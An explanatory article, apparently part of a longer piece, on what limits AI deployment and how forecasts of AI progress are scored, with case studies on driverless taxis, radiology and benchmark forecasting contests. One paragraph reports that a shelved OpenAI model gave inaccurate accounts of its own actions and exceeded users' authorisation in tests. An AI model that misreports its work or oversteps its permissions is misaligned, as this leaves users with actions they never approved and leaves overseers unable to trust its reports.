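# The limits of current AI technology and the accuracy of forecasts of its progress

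## What can hold AI back, and how forecasts of its progress are scored

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems for work that otherwise takes human thought, such as recognising images, translating text or writing software. The best-known systems today are large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and respond to requests with text, code or actions. Companies, investors and governments make plans based on forecasts of what these systems will do in a few years. Two questions bear on those plans, and people often argue about both at once. The first is what keeps a system out of everyday use, which may be that it cannot yet do the work or may be something else. The second is how accurate past forecasts of AI progress were, and how the forecasters responded to the results.

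### Tests and real work

Most public knowledge about AI systems comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. A high score does not guarantee much deployment, meaning use in real work, even when nobody has cheated. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in 2023, did very well on the bar exam for lawyers. *Beyond the AI hype*, a guide for policymakers that the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published in early 2025, discusses two complaints about such results from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*. The first is that the model had probably met some of the questions during training, and the second is that a lawyer's job is not to answer exam questions. Testing the model on a new exam would settle only the first complaint.

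AI systems are limited partly because their abilities are uneven in ways that surprise people. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call a model "jagged" when it performs at expert level on many hard tasks but fails at others that most people find simple. They trace the word to a 2023 study of knowledge workers, in which people's sense of how hard a task was did not predict whether AI could do it. In an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner notes that models from a year earlier answered about half of a set of PhD-level questions correctly but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

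Specific gaps in AI's abilities can close quickly. In a worked example by Morris and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about two standard deviations above the average human expert on a mathematics competition, but about one standard deviation below the human average on a set of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above average on both. Two tests are far too few to describe a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to illustrate their method.

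Toner thinks AI's abilities may remain uneven overall. Developers can train a model intensively on work whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. Training is much harder for work such as business strategy, where nobody knows for years whether a decision was right. Other work depends on information that nobody has written down, exposes the system to people trying to trick it, or has to be done by hand. If a model does nine of a job's ten tasks very well on average but cannot do the tenth, and that task is indispensable, an employer still cannot hand over the job.

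### Four explanations of slow deployment

When people talk a lot about a kind of AI system but hardly anyone uses it for real work, there are four common explanations, and they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What is in the way | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Technical limit | The system cannot do the work, or cannot do it reliably or cheaply enough | A better model arrives and use rises quickly, with no change in the organisation |
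| Hype | The claimed ability does not exist, or not to the degree claimed | Independent tests fail to reproduce the claim |
| Slow adoption | The users' side: organisation, law, liability, habit | Use lags behind an ability that the system has already shown |
| Deliberate restraint | A developer or government delays or withholds a capable system | A tested system stays unreleased |

Technical limits and slow adoption are the hardest pair to tell apart. Toner describes a colleague at Georgetown University who manages her research centre's finances. The job involves several awkward web portals, guidance documents that are partly out of date, and knowing whom to phone when something doesn't work. If an AI system fails at this, the cause could be the system's limits or the university's failure to write its rules down. Toner reports that when someone says adoption will be slow because workplaces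 must change their processes, someone else tends to reply that the delay will end with the "drop-in remote worker", a system that can do everything a human remote worker does. On this view, slow adoption is a technical limit, because a good enough system would work around the old documents as a new employee does. To find out who is right, the university would have to try a better model without changing its processes, or improve its processes while keeping the same model. Some obstacles don't need such a test. For example, a better model can't supply a licensed person's signature where the law requires one.

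An outside check can expose hype, but a failed check doesn't always mean a product was hyped. Some firms practise what CFG calls "AI washing", which means selling a product as AI when it has little or no connection with the technology, and an outside check should settle those cases quickly. A real AI system may fail for other reasons. Morris and colleagues note that users can fall short of a model's measured performance because they don't know how to prompt it, or because the benchmark didn't resemble their work. Claims about next year's systems can't be checked yet.

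In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it had also become better at completing complex tasks. The case shows both restraint and a technical limit, since OpenAI held back a capable, tested model because it could not reliably stay within its limits.

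OpenAI's competitor Anthropic went further at the end of November 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models and a delay in the early training of the next one from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. This looks like a clearer case of restraint, and Amodei says it has been costly. It is also harder to check from outside, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and a company that was late for ordinary reasons might well prefer to describe the delay as caution.

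One obstacle can also cause another. A firm that bought an oversold product in 2024 may refuse a good one in 2026, so hype can slow later adoption. It helps to ask in each case which obstacle would remain if the others disappeared.

### Why small error rates matter in long tasks

Reliability is the share of attempts at a task that succeed without human correction. It matters most for AI agents, models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. If an agent gets each step right with independent probability p and any error ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is p to the power n. A task of 100 steps therefore succeeds about 37% of the time when p is 99%, and about 90% of the time when p is 99.9%.

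*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to find the longest task a model can manage at a given success rate, dividing the logarithm of that rate by the logarithm of p, the model's accuracy per step. For a 50% chance of success, 99% accuracy per step allows about 69 steps and 99.9% allows about 693. The model can therefore manage a task ten times as long after an improvement that, on a test of single steps, is less than one percentage point and looks like the tail end of progress. This is one reason why a technical limit can be overcome suddenly.

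Researchers usually measure a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%, estimated from a curve fitted to its results on tasks of many lengths. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If so, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about a seventieth, with a further tenfold reduction at 99.9% and again at 99.99%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the research organisation METR, found a wider gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

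The formula can mislead because both of its assumptions are false for real agents. An agent can notice that its code has crashed, read the error message and fix the fault. METR's researchers read 63 failed runs by an older and a newer model, and found the newer one much better at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating them. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors in ten, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its chance of completing a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%.

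A model's earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, and asked them to look up words one after another and keep a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an openly available Chinese model, fell from almost perfect on the first step to below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong answers earlier in the conversation, accuracy on later steps dropped more than the conversation's length alone explained. Planted errors did not have this effect on "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The best of these in September 2025, GPT-5, completed more than 2,100 steps.

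How an agent's failure rate changes over the course of a real task remains unsettled. In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and accepted, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which every model's failure rate falls as the task proceeds. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a horizon curve cannot establish this, because it mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent fails at 10% of steps in half of its tasks and at 1% of steps in the other half. The average failure rate at the start is 5.5%. After 30 steps the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks, so the average among the remaining tasks is about 1.5%, although the rate has not changed in any single task. Zhao also analysed repeated runs of the same task, which provide information that the curve lacks, and found no model in METR's data whose failure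 rate clearly falls. That result rests on assumptions that the data cannot verify. Ord notes that two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 in how long a task can be at 99% reliability.

### Why benchmark scores follow an S-curve

A benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. When nearly all of them are too hard for current models, a model can improve a good deal while its score hardly moves. The score climbs fast once models can handle questions of the difficulty where most of them lie. It flattens again near the top, where only the hardest questions and any with wrong answer keys remain. A plot of score against ability therefore looks like a stretched letter S.

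Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write this as a formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a sets how steep the curve is. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Equal gains in capability multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, from 1 to 49 to 1 to 24. The same gain in capability would raise a score from 10% to about 18.5%, from 50% to 67%, or from 96% to 98%. So a forecaster who sees little progress in a rise from 2% to 4% may fail to anticipate the much larger gains that come on the steep part of the curve. Ho and colleagues add that they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since almost every result on them so far comes from the flat bottom of the curve.

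A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems all score so high that it no longer tells them apart. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that this usually takes one to three years. To address the problem, it uses results from many benchmarks to estimate a single score for each model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, released about a year later, scores 150. In Epoch AI's example, a model needs about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, where scores rise steeply with capability, and about 35 points to do the same on WeirdML, where they rise more gradually. Progress at the same pace would therefore look like a sudden jump on ARC-AGI and a slow climb on WeirdML.

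Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can capture a model's capabilities. They find that Anthropic's Claude models do better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Equal steps on the scale also may not be equal steps in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The index is good for ranking models and spotting changes in the pace of progress, but it is a poor guide to what a model 20 points higher will be able to do at work.

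### How a forecast is scored

A forecast can be scored only if someone can later determine whether it came true. Organisers of forecasting contests therefore specify in advance which benchmark, score and date will be used, and who will decide the result. A forecast such as "AI will soon transform office work" has no such rules, so its author and its critics can both claim to have been right whatever happens.

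A forecaster predicts a quantity by giving a median and an interval. Suppose the question is the best score on some benchmark next June. A median of 60% means she thinks the score is equally likely to be higher or lower than that. An 80% interval from 45% to 75% means she sees a 10% chance of a score below 45% and a 10% chance of one above 75%. If the score is 78%, her median was 18 points too low and the result fell outside her interval. One miss proves little, because an 80% interval should miss one time in five.

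Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About one in five of the events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance will occur. Measuring calibration takes many questions, and a forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

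The Brier score, which bears the name of the meteorologist Glenn Brier, rewards calibration and informativeness together. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave 10% to an event that then happened scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, which is very bad. Had it not happened, the score would have been 0.01. Saying 50% to everything earns 0.25 every time. (Some contests add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles all these numbers.)

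A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance gets a Brier score of 0.81 if it happens, but the forecast may still have been right. If the true chance was 10%, forecasting 10% on many such questions gives an expected average score of 0.09, while rounding down to zero gives 0.10, which is worse because lower scores are better. This advantage appears only on average, and reliable averages are hard to get in AI. Forecasts about twenty benchmarks in the same year are not independent, because if models improve faster than expected, most of the forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

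Forecasts about the 2040s can't be scored yet, so the main evidence of their quality is how they have been revised. A forecaster who already uses everything she knows should be unable to predict which way her probabilities will move next, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that she was slow to learn. Forecast dates, however, can move later without any mistake. If a forecaster gives an event a steady 10% chance of happening each year, her median date is about six and a half years away. If a year passes and the event hasn't happened, the median is still about six and a half years away, so her forecast date is now a year later.

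## Driverless cars and radiology: two early forecasts of replacement

In the mid-2010s, many people in AI expected drivers and radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, to be among the first workers replaced by AI. Both forecasts relied on an advance made around 2012, when neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of hand-written rules, became much better at recognising what is in a picture. Spotting a cyclist and spotting a tumour both require this ability, so five years seemed a reasonable guess for replacing either occupation. Neither was replaced by the predicted date. Driverless taxis have since begun serving passengers in more than a dozen American cities, but hospitals still struggle to find enough radiologists.

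### What the car companies forecast

These four forecasts each had a named author and a date, or something close to one.

| Forecast | Due | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's self-driving car project, March 2015: his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence at 16 | Late 2019 | Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, carried passengers in suburbs of Phoenix, mostly with an employee at the wheel |
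| Ford, August 2016: a car without a steering wheel or pedals in a ride-hailing service | 2021 | Ford had no such car in service, and a year later it gave up on Argo AI, the firm building its self-driving system |
| Waymo, March 2018: up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, enough for about a million trips a day | About 2022 | Waymo ran driverless taxis in parts of Phoenix and San Francisco, with a fleet in the hundreds |
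| Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla, April 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Tesla had none |

Tesla has since started on a far smaller scale. It began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no pedals or steering wheel, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a record from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The regulator put the total number of Cybercabs at about 1,000. Waymo had planned a million trips a day, or seven million a week. In May 2026 it was providing 500,000 a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). That was a fourteenth of the plan, about four years after the target date.

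All four forecasters had something to gain from optimism, since a date five years away helps a company attract investors and recruits. Hype explains why the dates were too early, but not why the cars took so long, because these companies badly wanted to sell rides and spent billions of dollars trying.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, discussed the delay with Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In about 2014, a friend at what is now Waymo took him for a drive around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the product was very close. He now says demonstrations leave him "extremely unimpressed", and points out that Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986.

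Karpathy calls the work after the demonstration a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, 99.9% is three, and each nine takes about as much work as the last. He thinks the team got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla. At that pace, going from 90% to 99.9999% would take roughly another eight to twelve years. A forecaster who assumed that the 90% version was nine-tenths finished would therefore be wrong by about a decade.

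Engineers fix a driverless car's common errors early, because the car meets them every day. The remaining errors come from a very long list of rare situations, such as a flooded road, a police officer directing traffic by hand or a lane that workers have closed overnight. A car must drive ten times as far to meet something that happens every million miles as something that happens every 100,000, and fixing the rarer problem prevents fewer errors. Each further nine of reliability would therefore take more work than the last if the company's methods stayed the same. But a growing fleet and better simulation find rare cases faster, which may be why the work per nine stays about level. Karpathy bases this rule on experience, not measurement, and he isn't sure how many nines his team achieved.

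A company must also prove that the car is safe, which takes a lot of driving. American drivers have a fatal crash roughly once in every 100 million miles. If a driverless car has fatal crashes at a rate of r per mile, its chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−rm). For a company to be 95% confident that its car is no worse than a human driver, this chance must be below 5% when r is the human rate, so rm must be about 3. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that this would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A major software update could restart the count, because the earlier miles were driven by different software.

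Waymo has only now driven about that far. Its figures to June 2026 add up to 271 million miles with no human driver, in five metropolitan areas. Compared with average human drivers over the same distance, the company counts 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries, a reduction of 95%. That implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. For crashes in which an airbag went off, the reduction is 82%, or about 78 crashes where human drivers would have had 435. These counts are large enough for a meaningful comparison, but human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes over that distance, which is too few to compare deaths meaningfully.

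Waymo chose the method and published the result itself, so outside checks matter. According to Quartz (2026), the research has been peer reviewed, but analysts object that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's human benchmark covers only surface streets, so it can't be used to judge the cars on freeways. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety made its own comparison. It analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, one of the four cities studied, Waymo's crash rate was higher than the human rate. The overall advantage seems real, but it may not hold in every new place.

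### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo's latest recalls cover its whole fleet, which has 4,488 vehicles according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The company operates in 13 areas according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), but 15 according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). It aims to reach a million paid rides a week during 2026, twice as many as in May.

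California requires operators to report their numbers, which provides a source other than Waymo's publicity. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses the state's data for July to September. Waymo completed about 1.53 million rides in California in September, or 357,000 a week. That was 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the previous peak, in April. Its cars had 6.0 collisions per million miles, including even the slightest contact. This was the lowest rate in the seven quarters that the state has published in this form.

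Waymo got this far partly by making the problem easier. Its cars carry many sensors, stay in areas the company has prepared, and get help from remote staff. Hubbard counts 161,824 occasions in the quarter when staff helped a car, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. If we treat each mile as one attempt, the cars managed about 99.5% of miles without remote help and about 99.9994% without touching anything. These figures measure different kinds of failure, since a car that needs help may just be stuck behind a delivery van. Together they show how a company can run a safe service before its software can handle everything alone. Karpathy says the human driver in such services has moved out of passengers' sight, though he admits he doesn't know the details of Waymo's system.

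Rare situations still cause problems that are hard to fix, as Waymo's freeway service shows. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), the company began running robotaxis on California freeways in November 2025. It stopped in May 2026 after its cars tried to drive through construction sites, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed freeway service in July. On 5 November, Potter reports, three Waymo cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department as calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and notes that the incidents came after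 Waymo's corrective work. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

Other repairs have also proved incomplete. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had driven past school buses with flashing red lights. Federal investigators have opened a query into that fix, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Some failures are so specific that an engineer would probably not have listed them beforehand. One of the November recalls came after a collision in which a Waymo followed a police officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) describes another case, in which cars slowed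 down at standing water on faster roads but did not always stop.

Tesla's record is too short to judge. The company extended its Cybercab service to Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026) counts eight Cybercab crashes in the federal data. Four involved cars with no driver, and these all happened below five miles an hour and injured no one. The other four involved test cars with a person supervising. Nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing the miles driven.

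Cost also limits the service. Karpathy said in 2025 that Waymo's cars were not yet economical, given the price of the vehicles and everything needed to run them. Hubbard finds that Waymo's cars now drive 47.9% of their California miles without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Each of these miles costs money and can require remote help, though some may be preparation for new areas, and human taxi drivers also drive without passengers.

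Technical limits, in both reliability and cost, account for most of the delay in driverless taxis. Arizona's governor explicitly allowed cars with nobody at the wheel in March 2018, so if law or public habit had been the main obstacle, driverless taxis should have spread there soon afterwards. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix only in October 2020, and in a limited area. Once the cars worked, passengers took to them quickly. Regulators have slowed expansion in California, where Waymo needed approval in August 2026 before it could serve Sacramento and San Diego, but this added months to a delay of years. The freeway ban is a legal restriction, but the state imposed it because the cars kept entering work zones, and has said it will review the ban when Waymo shows that they no longer do.

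### Hinton's forecast and what became of radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. He said people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning (the use of large neural networks) would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The five-year deadline passed in 2021, and the ten-year deadline runs out at the end of 2026.

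Radiologists are doing well. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* gives the average salary of American radiologists in 2025 as $571,000. Deena Mousa, writing in the magazine *Works in Progress* that year, gave a lower average of $520,000, up 48% from 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 35% over the same decade, so the real increase was about 10%. Mousa also reported that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025. Assodigitale's *L'IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026) cites a projection that the number of radiologists will grow by at least 26% over the next three decades.

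Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, adds that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists. Hinton's forecast was about radiologists, not the technologists who operate the scanners, but the shortage suggests that demand for scans is strong.

Hinton's advice would have had lasting effects if students had followed it. Medical school and radiology training take about nine years in the United States, so someone who began in 2016 would have qualified around 2025, during a shortage. According to Al Bayan's *توقّعوا نهايتهم فارتفعت رواتبهم..مهنة تهزم نبوءات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, Hinton has since said that he meant one task and not the whole profession. That fairly describes his claim about deep learning, but not his advice to stop training radiologists, which makes sense only if reading images is nearly all they do.

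Hospitals have plenty of AI software, so slow uptake can't be the whole explanation. Assodigitale reports that by early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology. The radiology tools draft reports, move urgent scans to the top of the queue and mark possible abnormalities. So AI is more widely deployed in radiology than in most of medicine, but it has replaced hardly anyone there.

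### Why the software did not replace the doctor

Most of these tools perform a single task, such as detecting a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray. A radiologist checks the same image for anything that might be wrong, including problems the referring doctor hadn't considered. To do without radiologists, a hospital would need tools for every part of the body and every kind of scan, and a way to handle findings that none of them covers.

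Accuracy can also fall when a tool moves to a new hospital. In a 2018 study in *PLOS Medicine*, John Zech and colleagues tested a neural network trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. They measured how often it ranked a scan with pneumonia above a scan without it, where guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.93 on new scans from the institutions that had supplied its training data, but 0.82 on scans from Indiana. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, which helped during training because pneumonia was far more common in one hospital's scans than in the other's. This clue did not help with scans from elsewhere, and testing only at the original hospitals would not have revealed the problem.

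General-purpose models might overcome the narrowness, since one model can answer questions about any image. In September 2025 Suvrankar Datta and colleagues published *Radiology's Last Exam*, a set of 50 difficult cases. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best model in the test, 30%. Two months later the same group reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 51%, higher than the trainees. Several generations of models have come out since, so the gap with qualified radiologists may well be smaller now. Because the cases were unusually hard, the scores are weak evidence of how well models read the ordinary scans that fill most of a radiologist's day.

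AI already does some routine radiology well. Álvaro Palazón, a radiologist in Alicante, says in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* that AI reads emergency X-rays of chests and bones about as well as a general radiologist or an emergency doctor, but worse than a specialist. That is one doctor's opinion, and the evidence for breast screening is stronger. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues at Lund University randomly assigned each woman either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a process in which AI sorted the scans and only one radiologist read most of them. The AI process found 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

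A hospital may still need radiologists even if software detects more than they do. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University, quoted by Assodigitale, imagines software that finds 95% of the nodules on a chest scan while radiologists find 90%. Out of 1,000 nodules, the software would miss 50. If its errors are independent of the radiologist's, she would catch 45 of those, and together they would find 995. But she would have to read the whole scan herself, so the software would improve detection without saving her any time. She would also need to know when to overrule it. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes. False alarms take time too. Palazón says that the software often mistakes a nipple for a tumour on chest X-rays, and that for now AI makes more work than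 it saves.

Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as advising other doctors, supervising scans, teaching and performing procedures. If software took over all the image reading and nothing else changed, a department of ten radiologists would still have work for about six. That would be a huge change, but a smaller one than Hinton's advice implied.

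The number of scans to read has also grown. José Luis del Cura, a former president of the Spanish radiologists' society, tells Xataka that AI has improved the quality of scans and that doctors now order more of them. When each scan becomes faster and cheaper, a health system can do more scans with the same staff, especially if patients were waiting. None of the four explanations of slow deployment covers this effect, because hospitals already use the software and still need radiologists.

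Liability and payment rules also protect radiologists' jobs. When a radiologist misses a cancer, the patient knows whom to sue. If a hospital let software read scans alone, it might have to bear that risk itself. American insurers generally pay for a doctor's interpretation of a scan, and a program can't bill for one. Ángel Morales, who coordinates the Spanish society's work on AI, says that European law forbids replacing radiologists because the AI Act requires effective human supervision of diagnostic systems. But lawmakers passed the act only in 2024, so it can't explain why radiologists weren't replaced in the eight years before that.

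Slow adoption seems to explain part of the outcome, since AI has come into use where the usual protections are weak. Spanish emergency departments often have no radiologist available, and Palazón says that emergency doctors there use AI and read X-rays better with it. The Swedish programme pays for two readers per scan, so it has a strong reason to save one. In both places the software was good enough and someone needed it, which suggests that rules and habits hold back some uses that would work today. But they would not have been decisive in 2021, when even a hospital free of every rule would have found the tools too narrow and too unreliable to run a department. Hype accounts for the five-year date and for the mistake of treating one task as a whole job. Deliberate restraint seems to have had little to do with the outcome, since companies brought their tools to market as fast as regulators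 would allow.

### How the delay looked in 2020

In June 2020 *The Economist* published a special report on the limits of AI. Its lead article, Tim Cross's *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in*, used driverless cars and radiology as evidence that AI had disappointed. Cross had good reasons for scepticism. He quoted the cardiologist Eric Topol, who wrote in 2019 that the hype about medical AI had "far exceeded" the science, and cited a survey in which 40% of European AI start-ups did not seem to use any AI.

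Cross described practical obstacles that slow AI down without reducing what it could eventually do. Data can be scarce or misleading, computing power is expensive, and large organisations take time to absorb anything new. The deeper problem, he thought, was that machine learning recognises patterns but lacks reasoning and common sense, which put fundamental limits on it "without another breakthrough". He wrote that driverless cars "may never arrive at all", and that language systems had only a shallow appearance of understanding, which would limit their usefulness.

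Some of this has held up well. In the report's closing article, *The future. Humans will add to AI's limitations* (2020), The Economist expected people to slow AI's progress further but thought another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, unlikely. Organisations have been slow, and there has been no AI winter. Cross was also right that driverless cars fail when they meet something unexpected, as Waymo's did again in November 2026.

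Cross was wrong to treat delay as a sign that a technology might have stopped improving. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix four months after the article appeared. Under the march of nines, a car that is improving steadily can look stuck for years, because passengers barely notice each added nine of reliability until the car can run without a driver. Language systems changed even faster. OpenAI had published GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, about two weeks before the article. It was a much larger version of an existing design, and the models that followed it became useful for work that Cross had thought out of reach. Whether that counts as the breakthrough he said was necessary is debatable, but researchers had already found most of the method when he wrote.

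Cross made a different mistake about radiology when he cited the worldwide shortage of radiologists as a sign that AI was falling short. The shortage continues in 2026, although the software is much better and far more hospitals use it, so the number of radiologists was never a good measure of what the software could do.

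## Contests to predict benchmark scores, 2021 to 2025

The early forecasts about drivers and radiologists came without agreed rules for judging them. Since 2019, a few organisations have run contests with such rules, and several pay for accuracy. Many of the questions are about what the best score on a particular benchmark will be on a particular date, which is fairly easy to check. Enough of these dates have passed to test the common belief that AI forecasts always turn out too low. Grey and Segerie (2025) make a more cautious claim in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, that capabilities "often emerge faster than experts expect".

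### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform where people earn money by forecasting accurately. He asked forecasters to predict the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. MATH contains problems from competitions for strong high-school mathematicians, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise actions in videos. The fourth measures robustness as the share of pictures that a system still classifies correctly after someone has altered them to fool it. The prizes totalled $5,000 for each benchmark.

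| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Robustness to altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, the forecasters thought a MATH score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The actual score, 50.3%, was above their 90% interval, so they had given a score that high less than a 5% chance.

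The forecasters had reasons to expect slow progress. The best model scored 6.9% on MATH when the contest opened. The benchmark's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and concluded that substantial progress would need better methods as well as bigger models. Better methods arrived within eighteen months. Google's Minerva combined a very large model with extra training on mathematical text, worked through problems step by step, and took the most common answer from many attempts. A score of 7% is also weak evidence of how close models are to the steep part of the S-curve. One reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, another language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication, so a jump of this size had a precedent.

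Google published the Minerva result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. It raised the record on the MATH benchmark from 7% to 50%, according to *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023). If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. This is a good reason not to read much into any single result, but the forecasters were wrong by much more than a day. They had expected scores to reach 52% in 2025, and even that had seemed surprisingly fast to Steinhardt.

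Weak incentives may have played a part. With 60 to 70 participants, the average prize came to about $80 per benchmark over the four years. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter, so some intervals were narrower than the forecasters wanted. Neither problem affected a separate forecast that Steinhardt bought for about $2,500 from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record. Its members gave only about a 25% chance that MATH scores would pass 50% by 2026.

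Robustness was the only measure that fell short of the forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that systems were gaining abilities faster than they were becoming safe to rely on, though a gap of four points on one benchmark is weak evidence for that.

### The second round

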